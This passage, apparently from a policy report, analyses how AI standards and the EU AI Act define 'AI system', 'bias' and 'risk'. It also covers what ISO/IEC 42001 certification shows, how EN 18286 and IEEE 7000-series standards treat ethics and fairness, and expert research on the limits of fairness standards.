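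Definitions also have to distinguish a chatbot from the model inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a file of parameters on a server is not an AI system, and the AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The distinction can determine who is responsible. In a Chinese case the paper describes, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat over obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

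SC 42's glossary does little to clarify what a model is. It defines one as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, a definition adapted from a 2006 standard. Sun and colleagues note that it isn't obvious what a modern language model represents. The draft amendment defines an AI model only as a model used in an AI system.

### Who borrowed from whom

Sun and colleagues compiled more than 80 official definitions of AI models and systems. They traced most of the major ones to the OECD, whose expert group had adapted its definition from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which is why the OECD's definition mentions influence on real or virtual environments.

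Tracing the phrase "human-defined objectives" is a first test of who borrowed from whom. The OECD's expert group wrote only of "a given set of Objectives", and the OECD Recommendation of May 2019 added "human-defined". The phrase then appeared in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 and in ISO/IEC 22989 in July 2022, so the published standard cannot have been the Commission's source. Trincado Castán treats the OECD definition as the relevant precedent for the proposal.

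The only section of SC 42's glossary that acknowledges the OECD is an annex that maps the two bodies' accounts of an AI system's life cycle to each other. Many entries in the glossary cite a source, but the entry for "AI system" does not. The OECD is still the most likely origin, directly or through the Commission, because of the shared phrase.

SC 42 may also have borrowed the word "content" from the EU. The OECD's 2019 text did not contain it. The Commission's proposal introduced outputs "such as content", and 15 months later SC 42's definition had the same three words in the same position. The OECD added "content" only in 2023, to make clear that generative AI was included. The match suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it, because SC 42 began drafting years before it published, and two groups describing the same technology can choose the same common word. SC 42's dated working drafts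 would settle the question.

The word "infers" was already in the position that EU governments adopted in the Council in December 2022, almost a year before the OECD revised its definition. The Council's text also required "elements of autonomy", and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, read this as narrowing the law towards machine learning. CEPS preferred a broad definition that the EU's AI Office could tailor to particular sectors.

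The European Parliament's position of June 2023 contained the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD published it, but this does not prove the OECD copied Parliament. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, described the parliamentary committees' text of that spring as a move towards the OECD's definition. Most EU countries also belong to the OECD, so wording could have passed between the two before either published it.

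The OECD openly aimed to bring its revised definition and the rules under negotiation in the EU and Japan closer together. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the new wording was expected to enter the AI Act, and it did. Sun and colleagues call this a two-way loop, in which the OECD revised its text with the Act in mind and the Act's final text then moved towards the OECD's.

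ISO/IEC 22989 is largely absent from this exchange. The words "engineered", "forecasts" and "automation" appear in its definition but not in the OECD's or the Commission's. None of them appears in Article 3(1), though one might have if EU lawmakers had worked from the standard. This comparison of wording does not depend on publication dates, so it also weakens the objection that lawmakers could have seen the standard in draft.

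"Engineered" did survive in NIST's framework, which refers to "an engineered or machine-based system" and credits both the OECD and ISO/IEC 22989. The standard thus influenced a US government document that some American laws now cite. The OECD's explanatory memorandum to its revised definition, OECD (2024), also quotes SC 42's wording to explain what a model is.

The Act's recitals call for close alignment with "international organisations working on AI", without naming one. ISO would fit that description, but the OECD's text had the advantage for lawmakers that governments had already approved it and anyone could read it for free. There is also a constitutional reason not to refer to a standard. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, argues that the definition should be changeable only through the EU's legislative process. A reference to ISO/IEC 22989 as amended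 from time to time would have let SC 42 change the scope of the law.

Europe now has two official definitions of "AI system". CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard on 26 June 2023 "without any modification", according to the notice reprinted by SIST, and national bodies had to withdraw conflicting standards. A year later the EU adopted the AI Act, which defines the term differently. Committees writing standards for the Act cannot simply rely on the ISO/IEC glossary. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the Commission drafted an updated request that set clearer limits on which definitions the committees could use, partly to stop them from adopting ISO material uncritically.

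### Two meanings of "bias"

"Bias", like "risk", has a broader meaning in ISO's standards than in EU law. ISO/IEC 22989 defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. This definition is neutral and partly statistical, so it includes a spam filter doing its job of treating advertisements differently from personal letters. SC 42 therefore calls the harmful kind "unwanted bias".

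The AI Act does not define bias. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A provider that finds a statistical bias must therefore also assess whether it could have any of these effects.

If a hiring tool invites 60 of 200 men (30%) and 40 of 200 women (20%) to interview, a tester can report a gap of ten percentage points. Whether this is unlawful indirect discrimination depends on what produced the gap. The same gap could come from a test of a skill that the job needs, which the employer may be able to justify, or from a rule against career breaks, which affects more women and would be harder to justify.

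A system can also be biased in the technical sense without discriminating in the legal sense. A tool that marks down applicants with old-fashioned email addresses has a systematic bias, but an email address is not a protected characteristic. Discrimination law becomes relevant if the address acts as a proxy for age. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC asks for procedures to detect bias and the "potential for proxy discrimination".

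Roberts and Ziosi point out that discrimination law varies widely between countries and may not cover harms to minorities such as stereotyping. An international committee has no single legal test to adopt, so a statistical definition is easier to agree on, and it lets engineers in different countries compare measurements.

JTC 21 writes for one legal order, so it has less reason to avoid the question of what bias is. By July 2025, its two finished documents on bias were a technical report on data and SC 42's specification on treating unwanted bias. Neither is a full standard, and Davis and Schmidt say that both avoid the question. The specification covers classification and regression, and Roberts and Ziosi question whether it can be applied to language models.

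For the AI Act, JTC 21 has been drafting its own text on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Davis and Schmidt warn that vague wording would give providers no real guidance, while detailed wording might not suit the many settings where companies use AI. In its draft request of January 2025, the Commission told the standards bodies to bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection. These experts can explain what a court would ask about the hiring tool, but the committee still has to turn their answer into steps an engineer can follow.

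## Management system standards: what certification shows

A standard on bias can specify what engineers should measure in a hiring tool, but someone in the company still has to order the measurement, read the result and decide whether to release the product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers this management work. India adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

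Outside auditors certify companies against this standard, and companies advertise their certificates to customers. To see what a certificate covers, suppose a software vendor sells a tool for ranking job applicants, and large employers use it on 200,000 applications a year.

### What the vendor has to do

The requirements fill seven clauses. ISO uses the same clause titles and much of the same text in its standards on quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that follows either one can extend its procedures to AI. The shared text also requires the vendor to decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI work.

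Under the first clause, on context, the vendor works out its role, the laws that apply to it and who has a stake in its AI, which here includes employers and applicants. It then decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. The next clause, on leadership, makes top managers responsible. They adopt an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements, and they give someone the authority to keep the system in line with the standard and report to them.

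Planning takes the most work. The vendor sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It assesses the possible consequences of each risk for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and chooses how to respond. It carries out a separate impact assessment of what the tool could do to people, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. The vendor also sets objectives for its AI work, which must be measurable "if practicable".

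The clause on support covers staff, training and records. The clause on operation requires the vendor to carry out its plans and to repeat its assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The clause on evaluation requires monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by top managers. If these reveal a failure to meet a requirement, the clause on improvement requires the vendor to correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

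The vendor sets its own targets throughout. For example, the standard defines data quality as whether data meets the organisation's own requirements for a given context. If the vendor requires 95% of the CVs in its training data to have readable dates, and they do, its data quality is good by this definition, even if nearly all the CVs came from men. A careful vendor would also add a requirement about gender balance, but the standard doesn't specify one.

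### Choosing the controls

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. They include a process for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, and event logs while the system is in use. Most require the company to define or document something.

The company first works out which controls its own risks call for, and it can design some of these itself. It then compares them with the annex to make sure it has not missed any it needs, but it does not have to adopt all 38 controls listed there. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

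One of the controls is a way for outsiders to report adverse impacts of the system. The vendor might exclude it, arguing that employers deal with the applicants and already handle their complaints. An auditor would have to judge whether this reason is adequate. If the auditor accepts it, a rejected applicant who suspects a fault in the tool has no direct way to tell the company that built it.

Two certified competitors can therefore have quite different safeguards, and a customer would need both statements of applicability to compare them. Under the standard, companies should make their necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives them considerable discretion to refuse.

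### How an auditor certifies a company

Certification bodies are the firms that issue certificates. Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check that these firms are competent. In March 2026, for example, BSI (2026) announced that it had added American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to its British and Dutch accreditations. BSI has several interests here, since it represents Britain in ISO, sells standards and earns money by certifying companies against them.

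The initial audit has two stages, according to KPMG. Auditors first examine the company's documents, then check whether it has put them into practice. Surveillance audits follow in the second and third years. Certificates typically last three years, according to AI CERTs, after which the company has to renew.

At the second stage, an auditor might pick a recent release of the hiring tool and ask for the risk assessment that the vendor's own procedure required. The auditor could also check that a manager with the right authority accepted the remaining risk, and interview staff about the AI policy. The audit covers the vendor's procedures and whether people follow them, so the auditor could complete it without testing the software on any CVs. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, makes the same distinction for the Standards Council of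 Canada: the standard calls for policy, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool".

SC 42 also wrote rules for the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds to the general rules that certification bodies already follow. Some of the additions protect the auditors' independence. A certification body may not advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management and then certify it. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name.

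Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of specific training. One year of AI-related experience is not much for judging how a company tests a complex model, though the audit team as a whole must cover the technical areas involved. Until the end of 2027, people can qualify to lead an audit team through experience with information security audits instead of AI audits.

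ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ask the client before the audit whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their job without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise product labelling. The vendor can tell employers that its management system is certified, but it cannot put a mark on the hiring tool that implies the auditors approved the tool. The earliest certificates predate all these rules, which come from ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025.

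### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to "effect of uncertainty" and notes that the effect can be positive or negative. But a later clause requires the company to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying this general approach to AI, and because it is only guidance, companies cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42001 refers companies to it for advice on managing risk, and under ISO/IEC 42006, audit teams are expected to know it.

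The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition comes from product safety law, which is mainly concerned with the people a product might injure. It excludes positive outcomes and does not depend on the manufacturer's objectives.

The two definitions can rank the same problem differently. Suppose the hiring tool marks people down for gaps in their employment history, and as a result 1% of applicants, or 2,000 people a year, miss an interview they would otherwise have got.

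A vendor assessing the risk to its own objectives might put the chance of a lawsuit at 2% a year, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed, and the cost at €500,000. The expected loss would be €10,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue of €20 million, so the vendor would rank the risk low.

Under the AI Act's definition of risk, the vendor has to start with the harm to applicants. With 2,000 cases a year, harm is practically certain. It is also serious, because people lose a chance at a job that they can seldom get back once someone else has been hired, and because more women than men have career breaks. The risk therefore ranks high, even if no applicant ever sues.

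ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to assess consequences for individuals and take its impact assessment into account, so an auditor should not accept a risk assessment that left applicants out. A note in the standard also allows companies to use a definition of risk based on harm, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, ISO's guide on safety. But each company chooses whether to use such a definition and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A vendor that recorded the harm to applicants but ranked it low under those criteria could probably pass the audit.

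### Why the Commission turned ISO/IEC 42001 down

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for a supporting standard. According to Smith, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the Act. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. In its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in the overall objective of their management systems.

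According to its scope statement, ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation develop, provide or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" while meeting its obligations. Legal compliance is one of several aims of the management system it describes, but it is the whole purpose of the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires.

The note that allows a definition based on harm doesn't help the case for a presumption of conformity, because authorities would have to presume compliance for every company that followed the standard, including those that chose the other definition. A company that chose the harm-based definition and treated the AI Act as its main objective could still end up with a system much like the one that Article 17 describes.

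The choice of controls creates a similar problem. The Commission judges standards against a checklist, which requires that they leave no room for arbitrary choices. Smith says that a standard for the AI Act may not, for example, let a company select from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Another item on the checklist is harder to apply. It requires standards to cover a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. A standard for Article 17 can hardly avoid covering the company, since the article includes resources and staff responsibilities.

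European companies can still use ISO/IEC 42001 despite the Commission's finding. According to EVS, Estonia's standards body, it is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001. The "EN" could mislead a buyer into thinking it is a harmonised standard for the Act, which it is not.

### What EN 18286 asks of the same vendor

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap. The table compares what the hiring vendor would have to do under each standard. The right-hand column follows iTeh's extract from the October 2025 draft, so the final text may differ.

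| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide which activities the system covers | List the AI systems it covers, taking account of the law and of each system's intended purpose |
| Goal | Achieve its own AI objectives and meet applicable requirements | Meet the AI Act's requirements for providers |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty, unless the vendor adopts a definition based on harm | Probability and severity of harm, including interference with applicants' fundamental rights |
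| Safeguards | Choose controls and justify any exclusions | Document how it meets each essential requirement of the Act |
| Affected people | Assess the impact on applicants and decide who may see the results | The same concern for applicants, with an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights |
| Changes | Plan changes and reassess risks when they are significant | Also control changes to the tool that could affect its compliance |
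| After the sale | Monitor the tool and plan how to tell users about incidents | Run post-market monitoring and report serious incidents |

The difference in the safeguards row matters most in practice. The essential requirements cover matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The vendor can meet each one with a harmonised standard, specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard or its own technical solution, but it cannot decide that a requirement is unnecessary.

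None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 deals specifically with human oversight, though a vendor may add one. Under EN 18286, by contrast, the vendor must show how a recruiter can oversee the ranking, for example through a built-in way to override the result.

The rules on incidents are also stricter. The draft uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the tool ranked women lower in violation of discrimination law, the vendor might have to report it to the authorities, even if nobody was physically harmed. The matching control in ISO/IEC 42001 is a plan for informing users, in this case the employers.

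JTC 21 partly kept the organisational idea of risk. One clause of its draft covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system itself, such as the departure of the only employee who understands the bias tests, and another covers risks from the product. Separating the two makes it harder for a vendor to trade off harm to applicants against its own convenience.

A vendor that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have some of the work done, because both standards require a policy, assigned responsibilities and controlled records. It would still have to redo its risk assessment and work through the essential requirements one by one.

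EN 18286 doesn't set a maximum gap between the success rates of men and women either. It relies on a companion standard for risk, which JTC 21 is still writing. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), explicitly excludes risks that organisations themselves face. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The vendor would still choose its own maximum gap, though it would have to defend its criteria with evidence.

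The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involves more scrutiny in one respect, because it requires an outside audit. Smith explains that most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance with the AI Act, and only certain biometric systems need assessment by an outside body. The hiring vendor could therefore apply EN 18286 without an external audit. However, the ISO audit covers a management system that the vendor had more freedom to design.

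### Who holds certificates

ISO surveys the number of certificates for its main management standards every year. Globalstd's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 9001 had 1,474,118 certificates and ISO/IEC 27001 had 96,709. The next survey, announced in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), covers accredited certificates valid at the end of 2025, so it would exclude certificates from unaccredited firms.

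Company announcements give a rough idea of how many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have been issued. In January 2026 the consulting firm BCG (2026) said it had been among the first 100 organisations in the world to obtain one. In October Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026) put the worldwide total at fewer than 400. Both companies benefit from making certification sound rare, and neither explains where its figure comes from. If Aventra's figure is roughly right, there is one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for every 240 or so information security certificates. That would fit the low uptake of AI standards that experts described to Roberts and Ziosi.

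Part of the reason may be a shortage of accredited certifiers. Canada's accreditation body approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 only in 2025 (Sartoretto). The joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four by September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). The standard is also new, and many companies that use AI may see no need for a certificate until a customer asks for one.

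Large AI developers were among the first to get certified. AI CERTs lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among them. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and also lists IBM's Granite models. These are secondary sources, and a company's name on such a list does not show which of its activities the auditors examined.

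The scope of AWS's ISO 42001 certificate is limited to four services: Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, according to AWS News Feed's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (2026). A customer of another AWS service cannot rely on it. The surveillance audit in November 2025 produced no findings, meaning the auditors found no failures to meet the standard. This result does not establish that Transcribe, which turns speech into text, works equally well for every accent.

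Some companies claim much more in their announcements than a certificate can support. Aventra Group said its certification allows corporate clients to "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that normally take months. A client that did so would skip questions that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit leaves open, such as how accurate a product is. G-P (2026), which sells AI-based services for hiring people abroad, presented its certificate as support for "secure, compliant, and responsible" hiring products. The certificate is evidence that G-P has a system for managing AI, but it cannot establish that the products treat applicants fairly or, given the Commission's view of the standard, that they comply with the AI Act.

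No published study appears to have tested whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification changes what companies do. Such a study would be difficult because companies that already manage AI well can get certified more cheaply and are probably more likely to apply, so certified vendors might have fewer complaints even if certification had no effect. A convincing study would have to follow the same companies before and after certification, compare them with similar companies that did not apply, and use outcomes that the companies do not report themselves. For now, claims that certification makes AI safer are based on the plausibility of the method.

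### A certified process and a harmful product

Critics of management system standards object that a company can follow every procedure and still sell a harmful product. Suppose the hiring vendor tests its tool and finds that 30% of men and 20% of women get an interview, which makes women a third less likely than men to get one. The vendor's own criteria allow a gap of up to 15 percentage points, so it can record the result, have a manager accept the remaining risk and put the tool on sale without breaking any of its procedures.

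An audit offers some protection against this. The vendor's policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, and the audit team must know the legal obligations that apply to AI. Auditors who saw the figures might ask how the vendor had concluded that the gap was lawful. But they do not rule on legality themselves, and a written legal opinion would probably answer their question.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why general standards avoid setting required outcomes. A single limit for all AI systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. AI is also usually one component of a larger system, so the harm depends partly on what people do with its output. A flawed ranking of job applications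 matters less if recruiters read every application than if they read only the top 20.

One solution is to write standards in two layers. General standards would set out methods, such as how to test a system and document the results, and sector standards would set the minimum performance required. A standard for clinical tools, for instance, could use the general tests and specify what share of sick patients a tool must identify.

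This is a good reason to leave numbers out of ISO/IEC 42001, but a weaker reason to rely on the certificate, because the second layer provides the protection and a company can get certified without it. Limits can also be set within one sector. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The vendor's tool would have failed that test, because its rate for women is two-thirds of its rate for men. The rule was only a starting point for inquiry, and European law has no exact equivalent, but it shows that a sector standard could at least specify when a vendor must explain a gap.

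Procedures have some value even when the standard sets no limits. A vendor with no management system might never have compared selection rates for men and women, and the records would help an investigator find out who knew about the gap. An employer thinking of buying the tool can also ask for the scope of the certificate, the statement of applicability and the latest selection rates by sex, and a certified vendor will find it hard to explain why it has no records.

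## Ethics guidance: can a committee settle questions of value?

An employer that gets selection rates from the hiring vendor still has to decide whether the gap between men and women is acceptable. More measurement cannot settle this, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Standards bodies have nonetheless written a good deal about AI ethics since 2016, but most of it covers how companies should work through such questions and lets them decide the answers.

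### Ethically Aligned Design

The best-known of these projects is the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE SA ran with volunteers. According to the Initiative, committees of more than a hundred experts wrote the first draft, published in December 2016. A co-chair of the committee on general principles recalls in a Robohub piece, also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, that members met mostly by phone and worked to a very demanding timetable. Readers sent over 200 pages of comments on that draft and over 300 on the next one, a year later. By the time the first edition appeared in 2019, more than a thousand people from business, universities and policy had helped to write, edit or review the text.

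The book sets out eight principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Some are very demanding. Under the transparency principle, the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable", which developers of large neural networks still cannot guarantee. The summary of the principles does not rank them. If explaining a rejection to an applicant required revealing other applicants' data, transparency would conflict with data agency, and the company would have to choose between them.

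*Ethically Aligned Design* is not a standard in ISO and IEC's sense, and it carries a notice that its views do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position. Its first edition also lacks three planned chapters, on autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Two of these are among the subjects people argue about most. The IEEE Global Initiative gives timing as the reason for the omissions.

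The initiative also started a series of formal standards, numbered from 7000, which IEEE SA put through its normal ballots. The initiative planned more than fifteen of these standards and a certification programme called CertifAIEd, in which assessors draw up a risk profile for an AI system and then evaluate the system against a set of criteria.

### IEEE 7000: from stakeholders to requirements

IEEE 7000 is the most general standard in the series. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote it, tells its history in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022). Work began in 2016, based on her textbook on ethical design. The group had 34 members, and 154 experts took part at some point. The group answered over a thousand comments in three ballots, and 93% of the 77 people in the balloting approved the text, where IEEE SA required 75%. The seventh draft became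 the standard in June 2021.

The group decided early on that the standard should not be mainly about AI, since that would have narrowed its purpose. It also decided not to start from a ready-made list of principles like the one in *Ethically Aligned Design*. Instead, a company has to find out which values matter to the people its product affects. The hiring tool can illustrate the four main steps.

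1. The vendor explores the context. It describes how employers will use the tool and identifies who has a stake in it, including applicants who will never see it.
2. It elicits values and ranks them. The standard draws on three ethical theories for this. Utilitarianism directs attention to the tool's good and bad consequences, virtue ethics to its effects on people's character, and duty ethics to the principles they feel bound by. The standard also recommends consulting local cultural and spiritual traditions. Applicants might say that they want a person to read their application, while recruiters might worry about losing their own judgement.
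3. It turns the values with the highest priority into requirements. "A person should read my application" could become a rule that the tool may sort applications but may not reject any.
4. It designs the tool around the risks to those requirements. If recruiters under time pressure might read only the top of the list, the vendor could have the tool show them some applications from further down.

A fifth process, transparency management, covers how the vendor shares information about this work. According to its abstract (IEEE, 2021), the standard also requires traceability, so a reader can follow a value through the requirements to the design. For example, an engineer who wants to remove the random applications from the recruiter's screen can look up why they are there.

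Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, argue that this method's advantage over earlier ones is that its process is traceable and repeatable. They add that developers need enough time and autonomy to use it. Many members of the working group had said that engineers get neither.

The method depends heavily on whom the vendor consults and how it ranks their views. The standard's abstract describes communication with "selected stakeholders", and the vendor selects them. Technology and Society explains that "ethical" here means compatible with the values of the communities where people will use the product, within human rights agreements and local law. Two vendors could both follow the standard carefully, rank speed and equal treatment in opposite orders, and build quite different tools. Under IEEE 7000, vendors make such choices deliberately and record them,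 but the standard does not establish which ranking is correct.

### Transparency and bias: IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7003

Other standards in the series start from a single value. IEEE 7001, also from 2021, treats transparency as something an assessor can test. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At a low level, users of a robot get general information about how it works. At a higher level, they can ask it to explain what it has just done. A product that keeps detailed logs can score well for investigators but badly for the general public.

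A set of levels resembles a measurable standard, which is rare in AI. But a company or its customer still has to decide which level each product needs. A high level may be worth the cost for a care robot but not for a vacuum cleaner.

IEEE 7003, on bias, appeared in December 2024. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis on European AI regulation, Gornet (2025) calls it the most comprehensive fairness standard so far. Under the standard, the provider first considers which biases it wants in the system and which it does not. A hiring tool, for example, is supposed to favour qualified people. The provider opens a "bias profile" to record how it deals with bias throughout the system's life. It then identifies the people the system could affect, and documents where the system's data comes from and how well the data represents them. After that, it assesses the risks and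 impacts of bias and evaluates both the design and the outputs.

A hiring vendor that followed IEEE 7003 would probably notice if nearly all its training CVs came from men, but one that followed only ISO/IEC 42001 could overlook this.

### A report and a job description

SC 42 chose a more cautious format for ethics: ISO/IEC TR 24368, published in 2022, is a technical report that gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI and sets no requirements. Gornet puts it among the broadest documents in her survey because it describes what is at stake without going into technical detail. Such a report can still help a committee or company new to the subject, and countries with different values presumably found it easier to approve a description than a rule.

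JTC 21's EN 18274 covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. The Commission had not asked for such a standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Focusing on people instead of products makes some sense if ethical questions depend on context, because a trained person can consider details of a particular case that a general document leaves out. However, two well-qualified ethicists could still disagree about the hiring tool, and an employee whose advice would delay a product launch also needs enough authority to be heard.

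### Evidence of use and influence

There is very little public information on how many companies use these documents. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset on who adopts which AI standards. Spiekermann mentions case studies of IEEE 7000, but the standard's developers have an interest in its success, and case studies do not show how widely the standard is used.

Other committees and experts have adopted or cited the IEEE's documents, though. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as a joint standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, in November 2022 (ISO 2022). Gornet found that *Ethically Aligned Design* is among the four charters cited most often in reviews of AI ethics charters. IEEE 7003 was the fairness standard cited most often in analyses of AI standards, years before it was finished. This is evidence that the documents influenced experts and other committees, but not that they influenced products.

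There is less evidence that *Ethically Aligned Design* shaped the OECD's AI principles of May 2019. It could have done so, since IEEE's drafts had been public since December 2016. Both texts cover human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability, but these themes were common by then. Gornet analysed 436 ethics charters and found that some principles had spread through the whole field. IEEE's more unusual ideas would be better evidence of influence, but none of the OECD's five headings mentions control over personal data, misuse or competence. The OECD does have a principle on fairness, a term that Gornet says *Ethically Aligned Design* never defines. IEEE may have contributed to the discussion that the OECD drew on, but there is no sign of direct borrowing in the texts.

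### Forty-two documents on fairness

Gornet collected 42 published or planned documents that deal with fairness in AI to find out how standards treat a contested value. She used a broad definition of "standard" that includes NIST publications and one company's internal rules. Almost half of the documents came from ISO, and almost half contained requirements and not just information.

Gornet found that AI standards, in theory the next step after ethics charters, are generally no more precise than the charters. The broader documents list fairness alongside transparency, human oversight and other desirable properties, and recommend sensible steps such as checking data for bias. They rarely specify how to do this or what result would be good enough. The documents devoted to fairness are more technical but mainly supply definitions and formulas. None of the 42 documents sets a performance requirement.

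The standards treat fairness more narrowly than the charters Gornet compared. In those charters, fairness included making systems accessible to everyone and consulting the people they affect. The standards deal mostly with bias, which computer scientists already know how to study.

Gornet argues that the documents lack precision mainly because most of them cover every kind of AI and because committees avoid hard choices about values, which they lack the legitimacy to make. Her comparison offers some support for the second reason. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which no outside body had to approve, goes into more technical detail than a similar German framework. For example, it requires teams to work with members of groups at risk and to collect more data where there are gaps. This is weak evidence, however, because it is only one example and because a company writing for its own engineers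 knows more about its products than a committee writing for everyone.

The survey has limits. Gornet labelled the documents herself and had to judge some of them, including SC 42's specification on treating unwanted bias, from published descriptions. She also expects the technical requirements to become more detailed as the work progresses.

### What 50 experts thought

Roberts and Ziosi reached similar conclusions by interviewing experts about a difficult case, fairness in large language models. They spoke to standards writers, members of rival consortia, and users in companies and governments. They wanted this range of interests because people who write standards tend to favour having more of them. One interviewee said that to some colleagues "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

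Most interviewees thought international standards could help make language models fairer, and they respected the established bodies' procedures. They also described four difficulties. Two are that few companies adopt AI standards and that civil society groups, small firms and poorer countries play too small a part in writing them. The other two concern fairness more directly.

Standards bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds, which suits a dispute over measurement but not one over justice. Some interviewees doubted that a single international standard on fairness was possible, because equality laws differ between countries. One said that using a standard based on the American four-fifths rule for hiring would be illegal in Britain. A likely reason is that a company might have to treat applicants differently by sex or race to reach the required ratio.

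The last difficulty is that the technology is complex and changes quickly. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and developers update their models far more often. Fairness is also harder to judge in language models than in hiring tools. A tester can count who gets an interview through a hiring tool, but a language model produces text for millions of purposes, so the tester would have to decide what counts as fair treatment in a story, a summary or a piece of advice. A bias in the model can also reappear in every product that other companies build on it.

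Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. One was for newer organisations to replace the established bodies, as the IETF largely did for internet protocols. But companies needed common protocols to make the internet work, and they have less reason to agree on strict rules that protect other people. Another was for the established bodies to work faster, but this could weaken the consensus procedures that earned them their reputation.

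They recommend dividing the work instead. Formal standards bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is fairly settled, and write general procedures that auditors can check. Business consortia and government AI safety institutes would handle "leading-edge" questions, such as how to test the newest models. For instance, a standard could require a company to evaluate its model, and the company could use a benchmark from MLCommons, the engineering consortium. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO and IEC committees, but the authors found weak ties between these committees and the safety institutes.

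Moving the details to a consortium or safety institute would help with speed, which may be because these bodies consult fewer people. It would do less to resolve disagreements about values, which do not always fade as a technology matures. Employers have used selection tests for a century, and people still disagree about what makes one fair. A consortium would also take on some of the value choices, since whoever writes a benchmark decides which biases it measures.

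### Why a standard cannot certify respect for rights

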